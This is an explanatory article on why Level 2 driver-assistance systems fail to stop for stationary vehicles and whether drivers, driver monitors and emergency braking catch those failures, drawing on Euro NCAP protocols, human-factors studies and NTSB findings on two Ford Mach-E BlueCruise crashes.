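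When adaptive cruise control misses an obstacle, it does not alert the driver that it has failed. Lane centering keeps steering, and the dashboard still shows that the system is on. Forward collision warning (FCW) may sound if it has detected the obstacle separately, but it cannot warn about an object missing from its own data.

Many dashboards show a symbol for the vehicle that ACC is following, and Euro NCAP awards points for showing it continuously. If the symbol disappears while a lorry is still ahead, a driver who happens to look down can spot the error. If ACC never detects a stopped car, no symbol appears for that car, so the driver can't notice one disappearing.

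### How Euro NCAP tests ACC

Track tests of these systems have a short history. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran some in 2018, and Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* dates the programme's own evaluations from the same year. The current tests with cars as targets cover much of the motorway speed range:

| Scenario | Speed of the tested car | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, on a straight road and on a curve | 60–130 km/h (37–81 mph) | Stationary |
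| Slower car | 60–130 km/h, or 70–130 km/h | 20 km/h, or 60 km/h |
| Braking car | 55 km/h | Brakes from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² |
| Car cutting in | 50 km/h, or 120 km/h | 10 km/h, or 70 km/h |
| Cut-out revealing a stopped car | 70 km/h, or 90 km/h | Departing vehicle at 50 km/h, or 70 km/h |

In the cut-out, a large vehicle blocks the view and, without indicating, begins to change lanes 3 seconds before it would reach the stopped car. The testers set ACC to its shortest following distance.

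At each speed, the car earns a full point if ACC alone prevents the collision, half a point if ACC slows the car by more than 15 km/h before AEB intervenes, and otherwise nothing. This scores ACC separately from AEB, so a car that does not slow for a stopped vehicle until AEB brakes gets no credit for its ACC.

To earn full marks at 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared must start braking at least 130 metres from the stopped car. A car with the Mach-E's 65 mph rule would score nothing against a stopped car at 110, 120 or 130 km/h, three of the eight speeds in that test. The cut-out tests only go up to 90 km/h, so they do not cover a lorry moving aside at full motorway speed, where ACC has the least chance of stopping.

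For stopped and steadily moving targets, the manufacturer predicts the result at each speed, and the laboratory checks only three speeds: the highest at which the manufacturer predicts full avoidance, the highest at which it predicts partial success, and one chosen at random. If a prediction fails, the laboratory also tests neighbouring speeds. It runs the cut-in and cut-out tests at every listed speed.

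The BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT were the first cars rated under the 2026 rules, according to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026). Euro NCAP gave the iX3's ACC 79% in the tests with other cars. That percentage alone does not distinguish a car that fails the cut-outs from one that struggles with stopped cars at high speed. BMW Group's *BMW iX3 achieves highest “five star” rating in first Euro NCAP test* (2026) reports 100% for pedestrians and cyclists, but full marks there require ACC only to take more than 30 km/h off the impact speed, so the car may not have avoided every collision.

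Under the previous rules, the Kia EV3's ACC scored 25.3 points out of 40. It avoided or mitigated a collision in every scenario, including the cut-out, and the car received the top grade for assisted driving, "Very Good".

These grades are a weaker measure of ACC than a buyer might expect. Under the current rules, cut-outs account for at most 4.5 of the 200 points, and "Very Good" requires 160, so a car could fail every cut-out and still be graded "Very Good". A car can also get a low grade for reasons that have little to do with braking. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) explains that the Tesla Model S received only "Moderate" partly because the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing suggested full automation, and because the system resisted the driver's steering. The same car scored 94% for its safety backup, which includes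 emergency braking.

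## What it takes for a driver to catch a failure

ACC usually gives no warning when it misses a stopped car, so the driver has to notice the failure by watching the road. The safety argument for Level 2 depends on drivers noticing in time to act.

A manual driver avoids a stopped car in four steps: looking at the road, recognising the hazard, deciding what to do, and braking or steering. After recognising the hazard, a driver supervising ACC must also realise that the car is not going to respond. Manual drivers don't need this extra step because they don't expect the car to brake for them.

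### Looking at the road

Concern about the first step predates ACC. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch for failures, which people do badly. She wrote that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Better automation makes the job harder because even less happens.

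Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied this effect, known as complacency, in a 1993 experiment. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when watching the engines was their only task, so complacency depended on having something else to do. A Level 2 driver has less driving to do than a manual driver, but usually has a phone and a touchscreen within reach. The NTSB found that the infotainment system had distracted the Mach-E's driver in San Antonio.

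Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite earlier findings that drivers may look away from the road for longer when a Level 2 system is running. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that drivers' minds wander during monotonous driving, and that a driver who has lost track of the situation needs time to understand it again, which a sudden failure may not allow.

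*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees. In the first, 30 people supervised a car for half an hour as it followed another, with no alerts if they stopped paying attention. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at least once. The longest lapse lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when a hazard appeared. Participants were asked to supervise the car but were also told it could drive itself for the whole trip, which may have encouraged these lapses.

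A few very long glances away from the road can create most of the danger even when the average glance looks safe, as William Horrey and Christopher Wickens showed with simulator data on glances at an in-car display. At 75 mph, a car covers about 67 metres during a 2-second glance and nearly 270 metres during an 8-second one. In San Antonio, a single 8-second glance could have used up all the time an attentive driver had to spare.

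Attention reminders helped in the second Volvo experiment, where nobody looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds. But reminders only help with the first step, getting drivers to look at the road, and a driver who is looking can still miss what is on it.

### Recognising a rare hazard

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe tested this in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022) with dashcam clips lasting a third of a second. Participants watched hundreds of clips and reported whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly.

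| Share of clips with a hazard | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 4% | 40% |
| 1% | 57% |

Sixteen people saw the 50% and 4% conditions, and another 32 saw the 10% and 1% conditions. When hazards were rare, participants could still tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a hazard. Between the 50% and 4% conditions, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, while misses more than doubled. Carmakers similarly raise a system's threshold to prevent phantom braking.

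Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with other drivers' danger ratings of the same clips. People missed fewer of the hazards rated most dangerous, but in the main experiment they still missed them at least twice as often when hazards were rare as when they were common.

The 57% can't be taken as a miss rate for real driving. Drivers normally have more than a third of a second to look, and each participant in the 1% condition saw only five hazards, so a single miss changed that person's score by 20 percentage points. The effect also depended on feedback. When the experimenters stopped telling people after each clip whether they had been right, the miss rate in the 4% condition fell to about 27%, close to the 24% in the 50% condition.

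Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers notice when they have braked unnecessarily, and that this feedback may make them less willing to respond next time. ACC could strengthen this effect because it handles most of the slowing, which makes situations that need the driver rarer. That is an inference, since nobody in these experiments was supervising a car.

Uncertainty may also slow people down. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond to a warned hazard when every clip contained one, and 1.67 seconds when only half did. The figures come from separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may account for part of the gap.

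### Waiting for the car to brake

Suppose the driver has recognised the danger from the stopped car. At 75 mph, if they take 1.5 seconds to respond and then brake hard, they have to start responding about 3.9 seconds before they would hit it, whether or not ACC is on.

A manual driver has no reason to wait until then. A Level 2 driver does, because ACC may be about to brake. The driver can be sure that ACC has failed only after the last moment at which its own, gentler braking would have been enough:

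| Seconds before impact, at 75 mph | ACC brakes at up to 3.5 m/s² | ACC brakes at up to 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment for ACC to start braking and still stop | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Last moment for the driver to start responding | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Time to conclude that ACC has failed | 0.9 | None |

If the weaker system fails to brake, the driver has less than a second to notice before it is too late to stop. With the stronger system, the driver must react at least half a second before the last moment when ACC could still stop the car. A driver who waits until that last moment, then takes 1.5 seconds to brake hard, hits the stopped car at about 36 mph. Swerving may still avoid the crash if the next lane is free.

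Drivers have a better chance of catching a failure if their ACC normally brakes well before the last moment. The example system in the previous section began braking at 189 metres, or 5.6 seconds, which would leave the driver about 1.7 seconds to notice that braking had not started. This works only if the driver knows when braking normally starts and the car is consistent about it.

Experience can teach drivers to intervene too late. Braking early is safe, but the driver never learns whether the car would have handled the situation. Drivers who wait see the car handle it almost every time, so waiting comes to seem reasonable. The first time the car fails, they may not realize it until it is too late to stop.

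At Level 3, the car asks the driver to take over. In *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study, drivers had eight seconds to respond to a spoken request and an on-screen message. Level 2 drivers may get no such request. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash in December 2022 in which a car with Level 2 assistance approached roadworks on a straight, well-lit expressway. The car gave the driver no warning, braked and steered only when it was close, and hit a works vehicle.

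Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, tested whether ACC delays drivers' braking. In a simulator, 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h (62 mph), first with older cruise control, which never brakes for traffic, and then with ACC. The van braked six times in each drive, and two of those times ACC failed to respond and gave no warning. Drivers braked significantly later in these failures than with older cruise control.

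Afterwards, 27 of the 49 drivers said they were alerted when the car did not brake as they expected. Another 12 had noticed the gap closing too far, and nine had not noticed a failure at all.

The researchers also modelled the delay mathematically. As a car closes on the vehicle ahead, that vehicle looks bigger and grows faster. Dividing its rate of growth by its apparent size gives a measure called looming, which is roughly one divided by the time to collision. In simplified form, the model is

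rate at which evidence builds = *k* × (actual looming − expected looming) − *m*

The driver brakes when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. The constant *k* sets how strongly the driver reacts to unexpected looming, and *m* represents other evidence about whether to brake. In the model, a driver using older cruise control expects no looming, so all of it counts as evidence. A driver using ACC expects the gap to shrink somewhat before the car's braking takes effect, so only looming beyond the expected amount counts. Evidence therefore builds more slowly, and the driver brakes later.

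In a rival version of the model, monitoring makes drivers less alert, which lowers *k*. This version fitted the data slightly better, but it also predicted that the delay would be much shorter when the van braked harder. The experiment did not confirm this, so the cause of the delay is less well established than the delay itself.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, May 2026) reported a delay in city driving too. In the study, 48 people drove a simulator at 30 mph, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. When a pedestrian crossed or an oncoming car turned in front of them, drivers looked at the hazard equally early in both modes. But they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.05 seconds later at Level 2, after the car had travelled another 9 to 14 metres.

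The experimenters had told participants that the system could not respond to hazards, so waiting for the car to brake is not an obvious explanation for the delay. They had also asked participants to keep the system on as much as possible, which may have made them reluctant to intervene. Drivers with their hands off the wheel also had to put them back. Supervising the system can therefore slow a driver's response even when the driver knows that the car won't help.

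### Watching the hazard and still crashing

In the other two Volvo experiments, the car did not brake for the hazard. The 76 drivers followed another vehicle for half an hour at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), then saw it swerve around an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about 3 seconds ahead of them. Victor and colleagues report that 21 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went through the videos to see when each driver reacted. The object had first come into view about 11 seconds away, before the vehicle ahead hid it again. They compared drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation with drivers who reported low trust:

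| Median time before reaching the object | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, long before the object was close, but the high-trust group acted later. At 70 km/h, a driver has to start braking hard about 1.4 seconds before reaching the object to stop in time, so the typical high-trust driver began to steer when it was already too late to stop. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked. One driver told the researchers, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act."

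Drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their answers. Some who hit the bag also said that it was a controlled test and that hitting the bag would probably not have been dangerous. Because nobody faced the same hazard while driving manually, the 28% doesn't show how much automation raised the risk.

The experiment also does not show that watching the road is unimportant. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. They were watching the road at the critical moment, but may have had a poorer sense of what the car was doing.

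Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to whether they crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 in the same experiment who did not have to. The requirement may matter more in other kinds of failure, since Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures when the system required their hands on the wheel.

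### Why drivers often succeed

The same experiments also support the case for relying on drivers. Almost three-quarters of the 76 drivers avoided the object without help from the car, and none of the low-trust drivers hit it. People who expect ACC to miss stopped cars have no reason to wait for it to react, so they can respond much as they would in manual driving.

Drivers outside the laboratory also catch failures. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described taking over to avoid an object in the road that a passenger had spotted but the car's display did not show. Another braked when the car accelerated towards a moving train that had disappeared from the display. A third, waiting to turn right, predicted that the car would drive at a pedestrian on the crossing. These drivers were watching for mistakes, as Level 2 requires. We can't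 tell from these interviews how many hazards went unnoticed, because they were about interventions.

Drivers also adjust their use of ACC to the traffic. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch ACC on and off freely in a simulator. Participants used it for less of the time on the more complex drives, which had denser traffic and, in some cases, roadworks. Doing mental arithmetic, a stand-in for a demanding phone call, did not significantly change how much they used it. People may adapt to a difficult road more readily than to their own distraction, although an experiment this small could miss a modest effect of distraction. The study did not test whether distracted drivers catch failures, and pressing the brake pedal did not override ACC in its simulator.

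Supporters of Level 2 also argue that it makes driving less tiring and frees attention for hazards. Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this. Drivers at Level 2 were about half a second faster to notice a pedestrian who approached from the left and stopped at the kerb, but the study found no such advantage for the other five types of event.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Halin and colleagues cite research in which automation reduced stress but increased drowsiness, and a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving. Lee and colleagues describe a 40-minute study in which drivers pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Drivers did about as well overall at Level 2 as in manual driving, but their performance declined more over the drive at Level 2. Drivers may therefore get worse at supervising during a journey even if they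 feel fresher at the end of it.

A study of real-world driving cited by Halin and colleagues found that drivers often switched between levels of automation, but not necessarily to avoid an immediate danger. In many cases, they switched because the system did not behave as they expected or preferred. Frequent interventions therefore show that drivers are engaged, but not that they would respond in time if the system missed a stopped car on a dark motorway.

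### Whether training helps

If the problem is that drivers expect too much of the car, explaining its limits should help. The Volvo researchers tried this in their third experiment. Participants attended a 30-minute class on the driver's responsibilities, where they were told that the car did not detect objects in the road. They also watched a video in which the driver had to brake for or steer around an undetected obstacle. In the second experiment, participants had read only a two-page manual.

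The class made little visible difference. Among drivers who faced the bag of rubbish without having to hold the wheel, four of the 15 who had taken the class crashed, compared with five of the 16 who had read the manual. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the class clearly did not eliminate crashes. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless driving by the car can override what people learned beforehand.

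A warning did not help in the clip experiments either. Kosovicheva and colleagues told half the people in the 10% and 1% conditions that observers often miss rare events and urged them to look carefully. Those warned missed rare hazards about as often as the others.

Drivers may learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. In the study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers braked sooner the second time ACC failed to respond to the van. But experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another. Halfway through the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, after seeing that the car could make mistakes, five of the 16 still hit the bag. A driver who has learned that lane centering drifts where lane markings are worn may still trust ACC to stop the car.

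Professional monitors get more practice. In 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of prototype automated cars operated by Avride. According to *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*, the company says a trained safety operator was supervising the car in every crash. NHTSA's videos show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped traffic, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked their path. Avride says that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users' actions led to many of them.

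Avride's cars are prototypes of a system meant to drive without supervision, not consumer Level 2 vehicles, and their operators monitor them as a job, mostly in cities. Training and alertness should make these operators better supervisors than ordinary drivers, but a prototype may also make more mistakes, and more unusual ones, than a production car on a motorway. The crashes prove that trained operators do not catch every failure, but the share they do catch cannot be worked out from an investigation of crashes, which leaves out every occasion when someone braked in time.

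## How a car judges whether the driver is watching

The second premise of the safety argument is that the car can detect when the driver is not watching. Because no sensor measures attention directly, the car checks for a physical sign that usually accompanies it, such as a hand on the wheel, and issues an alert when that sign is missing.

| Signal | What it indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
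| Steering torque | The driver is applying some turning force to the wheel | A driver looking elsewhere, or a weight attached to the wheel |
| Hand contact | A hand is touching the rim | A driver looking elsewhere |
| Head position | The face points towards the road | Eyes that have moved without the head |
| Gaze | The eyes point towards the road | A phone in the same line of sight, or a wandering mind |

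A torque check is the easiest for a driver to satisfy. Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, ran for 37 minutes of the trip that ended in a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. According to the NTSB, it detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a system that relies on torque alone earns no points for checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel.

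Cameras measure attention more directly, but a driver's head and eyes can point in different directions. Euro NCAP calls turning the head to look at something an "owl" movement and moving mainly the eyes a "lizard" movement. A camera that tracks only the head will not detect that a driver is reading the centre screen if their face still points forward.

Even perfect gaze tracking would not show whether the driver has understood the scene. In the Volvo experiments, some drivers hit an object while looking at it, and a gaze monitor would not have alerted them. Ford's monitor is also not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness function, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it is no use while BlueCruise steers.

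### Ford's five-second timer

A camera on top of the Mach-E's steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes whenever BlueCruise is running. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, including the instrument panel, the centre screen, the side windows and the footwells, and classes the driver as attentive only when they are looking through the windscreen.

If the driver looks at other zones for more than 5 seconds without a break, the car issues an alert. A driver looking at the instrument panel gets a message there, then a chime 3 seconds later if they have not looked up. A driver looking elsewhere gets both at once. If the driver still does not respond, the car adds a continuous sound and a physical alert, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

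The timer's weakness is that a single 0.2-second look at the windscreen is normally enough to reset it. A driver could look at the screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole journey without an alert, while looking away 96% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres during each look at the screen. After an alert for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, the system requires a longer look at the road, but Ford told the NTSB that such situations are atypical.

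A fifth of a second is very little time to understand what is happening on a road. Participants in the dashcam experiments missed many of the rare hazards even though they had a third of a second and were doing nothing else.

### The last glances in San Antonio

The monitor in the San Antonio car recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the last 5 seconds before impact:

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration |
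|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the screen for 4 of the 5 seconds, probably to follow directions to a charging station. Every look at the road reset Ford's timer, so the car gave no alert. It rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was also shorter than NHTSA's recommended 2-second maximum for in-car devices. Ford's timer and NHTSA's 2-second limit both apply to each glance separately, not to the total time spent looking away.

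Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away lasting 3 to 4 seconds, and a short distraction as repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period.

| Rule | Limit | In the last 5 seconds | Alert from these glances alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 5 s without a break | Longest look away: 1.6 s | No |
| Euro NCAP, long distraction | 3–4 s without a break | Longest look away: 1.6 s | No |
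| Euro NCAP, short distraction | 10 s in total within 30 s | Total: 4.0 s | No |

Data that the car had sent wirelessly to Ford go back further and show two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert followed at least 5 seconds of looking away, or 8 seconds if the driver had been looking at the instrument panel. The NTSB added these periods to the final 4 seconds and calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate is probably a little high, because most of the look that triggered the first alert happened before those 30 seconds began. The alerts and the gaze record alone establish only about 10 seconds of looking away in that period.

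Euro NCAP's cumulative 10-second limit could still have triggered an alert. The driver's two long looks away lasted at least 10 seconds in total, and both fell within the 30 seconds before the second alert. If he did not look at the road long enough between them to reset the count, the limit would have triggered an alert by then, 8 seconds before impact. If he did reset the count, it might have reached 10 seconds only in the last few seconds before impact, or not at all.

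On this evidence, the cumulative rule might not have warned him any sooner than Ford's system did, but a 3-second limit on single looks would have warned him at least 2 seconds sooner. An attentive driver had to start responding about 3.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. An alert 10 seconds before impact would therefore have left about 6 seconds to notice the Honda, instead of 4.

Ford's timer and Euro NCAP's count also differ in what happens after an alert. The Honda was about 270 metres away and in plain view when the second alert sounded. The driver presumably looked up, since the alerts would otherwise have escalated, but he was soon looking at the screen again. Ford's timer did not carry over the earlier distraction. The NTSB describes Euro NCAP's count as resetting only after a 2-second look at the road. Under that rule, his last three looks at the road, which totalled 1 second,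 would not have cleared a distraction the car had already detected.

The 2-second figure is less firm than it sounds. Under the July 2026 protocol, a short distraction ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to "fully interpret the road situation", but the protocol gives no minimum time. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), the October 2025 version that the NTSB cites, uses the same wording. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares the reset time, and the test driver keeps each look at the road shorter than that. Euro NCAP reviews the carmaker's strategy beforehand, but the track test checks only whether the car follows it. A car with a short reset time could therefore still have some of Ford's problem.

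### A phone in front of the windscreen

In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds. But an image from the same camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB believes she was probably using a phone.

Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. They had a driver look at markers on the windscreen and just below it, and at a phone held above the steering wheel, first horizontally and then vertically. Both times, the car classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, the car correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments. It also classified the markers correctly, except that with the phone held horizontally, its reading for one marker below the windscreen alternated between the road and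 the instruments.

The monitor estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but does not identify what the driver is looking at. In the test, the phone was between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen, so the driver looked towards the windscreen to read it. The camera faced the driver and could not see the phone. The test used one car and one driver, so it can't show how often this mistake happens, but it does show that a driver could read a phone without an alert.

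Euro NCAP's advanced test covers some phone use of this kind, including phones held at the upper left and right of the steering wheel and in front of the windscreen to either side. It excludes the central part of the windscreen, directly ahead of the driver, which is close to where the phone was in the NTSB's reconstruction. The advanced test is also worth only 2.5 of the 25 points for driver monitoring, so a carmaker loses few points by skipping it.

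### Ratings and legal requirements

Euro NCAP's criteria affect a car's rating but not whether the carmaker may sell it. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake* reports that drowsiness and distraction alerts are worth 25 points from 2026, up from two.

Euro NCAP also grades monitoring separately for Level 2 systems. The car must switch off its assistance within 10 seconds if the monitor stops working, for example because the camera is blocked. But carmakers may let drivers look away for longer at Level 2 than in manual driving, so a 3-second limit can rise to as much as 4.5 seconds. If the same proportion applies to a 4-second limit, it could rise to 6 seconds, which is longer than Ford's limit.

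Carmakers have to tie this extra time to driving conditions. Euro NCAP's examples of when to be stricter include when pedestrians or cyclists are present, when the set speed is above the speed limit, and when a vehicle is 3 seconds or less ahead. The last condition works only if the car has detected the vehicle, so the driver may still get the extra time if the sensors have missed a stopped car.

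European Union law requires distraction warnings. According to the NTSB, the requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026. The system must monitor the driver's gaze and issue warnings in both manual and Level 2 driving.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets approval rules for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It requires a system to monitor whether the driver is physically and visually engaged, and to escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond.

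The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop one with SAE International and then make it mandatory. NHTSA later reported that SAE International had shown little interest, and continued the research itself, presenting early results in November 2025. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitors in all new cars capable of Level 2. The monitors would have to add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time their alerts to keep glances away short. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, although it considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than torque sensing alone.

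For now, American buyers have to rely on voluntary ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checks how accurately a monitor tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it notices a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. In March 2024, the institute published its first ratings and graded 11 of 14 systems "poor". Good ratings from other organisations have not guaranteed a strict monitor. Consumer Reports, for example, rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems.

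### Whether alerts change what drivers do

Alerts can prevent the longest lapses, as the reminders in the Volvo experiments did, but a driver can respond to an alert without supervising the car. In a ten-minute stretch of data that ended about five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and each time he did so within 2 seconds. The two alerts in the last half minute before the crash probably also got him to look up, but not for long enough to notice the Honda.

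Drivers may come to treat alerts as routine. The NTSB cites a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025) in which drivers using hands-on Level 2 systems received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. That frequency suggests the drivers had not learned from the warnings to keep their hands on the wheel. A driver can learn to wait for the warning, touch the wheel and let go again. With a fixed gaze timer, drivers could develop a similar habit of glancing up just before the timer runs out.

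In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), owners of Level 2 systems from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating the car as self-driving. A monitor that works well with cautious owners may therefore work less well with owners who think the car can drive itself.

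A lockout takes the automation away instead of only alerting the driver. Euro NCAP offers bonus points to systems that lock a driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within 30 minutes. Because Euro NCAP caps the total score, a car can earn full marks without a lockout. The available data show only two eyes-off-road alerts in the 25 minutes before the San Antonio crash, so with Ford's 5-second limit, a lockout after three would not have come in time. With a stricter limit, the system might have counted more distractions. Lockouts could discourage misuse, but drivers could also learn to stay just below the limit.

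Some systems take another approach and give the driver more to do, by making it easy to steer alongside the automation and by holding the car less precisely in the centre of the lane. The NTSB cites research suggesting that this keeps drivers more engaged, and considers it stronger than telling drivers to pay attention. Only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit.

### Privacy and unnecessary alerts

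A camera aimed at the driver's face raises privacy concerns. BlueCruise's monitor saves data, including an image of the driver, only when an event such as an airbag deployment, sudden braking or an AEB activation triggers it. Ford also selects a limited number of cars at random and collects records of when their drivers look away. Drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, but they can later withdraw consent and keep using it.

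The NTSB could not have reconstructed where the San Antonio driver was looking without these records, and it wants carmakers to record more, including alerts to the driver. But monitoring does not require recording, since a car can time a glance and sound a chime without saving or sending an image.

Frequent alerts are a more practical problem. With a stricter limit, the car catches more distracted drivers but also gives more alerts for harmless glances, much as a lower braking threshold causes more phantom braking. Irritated drivers may ignore the alerts or, when driving manually, turn the monitor off. Euro NCAP's test drivers note irrelevant alerts during road tests, and the organization may withhold or withdraw points if a feature causes serious problems with driver acceptance.

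Euro NCAP also lets carmakers suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, if the car responds to distraction in other ways too. In San Antonio, this could have removed the second alert, which sounded while there was still time to stop.

Alternatively, the car can make forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking act at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. The change must take effect within a second of the driver looking away. It also applies when the driver looks at mirrors or instruments, for which Euro NCAP awards no points for warnings. The driver may never notice the change. At 75 mph, a car travels almost 7 metres in 0.2 seconds, but acting earlier helps only if the car has detected the obstacle.

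## Automatic emergency braking: what it is built and tested to catch

The third premise of the safety argument is that AEB acts when the driver does not. AEB must then detect the obstacle, recognise that a collision is imminent and stop the car without any help. This gets much harder as speed rises, and most AEB tests have used speeds well below those at which people use Level 2 on motorways.

### From detection to braking

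AEB usually uses the same sensors as ACC and begins in much the same way. It detects an object, tracks it over several measurements and predicts whether the two paths will cross. It then estimates the time to collision and calculates a confidence level that the object is real and in the way. If the time is short and the confidence high enough, the car warns the driver. If the driver does not respond and the time keeps falling, the car brakes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule that makes AEB compulsory in the United States, also includes adding force when the driver brakes too gently as part of AEB.

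The car keeps moving during every step. Several consistent measurements are better evidence than one, but at 62 mph (100 km/h) a car travels 14 metres in each half-second the software takes to collect them.

The warning may come only shortly before the braking. UN Regulation 152, the approval standard for AEB in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply it, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or by the time braking starts if the system cannot predict the collision early enough. Drivers in the simulator study that the NTSB cites needed 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking away. A driver reading a screen when the warning sounds could therefore still be reacting when the brakes come on.

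### Why braking needs more certainty than a warning

A false emergency stop is more dangerous than a false warning, which is annoying. Braking at 1 g, near the limit of a car's grip, slows the car by about 22 mph in one second, and the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

A simple rule shows how this affects the design. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *F* the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

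*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *B*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency braking for a real hazard has a benefit of 1,000 units and braking for nothing does 250 units of harm. The car should brake only if the hazard is at least 20% likely to be real. A warning has a smaller benefit, say 500, because the driver still has to respond to it, but a false warning does only 5 units of harm. The car should therefore warn the driver when the probability reaches about 1%. Between about 1% and 20%, it should warn without braking.

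The Mach-E in Philadelphia was briefly in that position. According to the NTSB, it requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds before the crash, but its confidence was too low to trigger emergency braking. The data do not show whether the warning reached the driver, but she could not have reacted in time.

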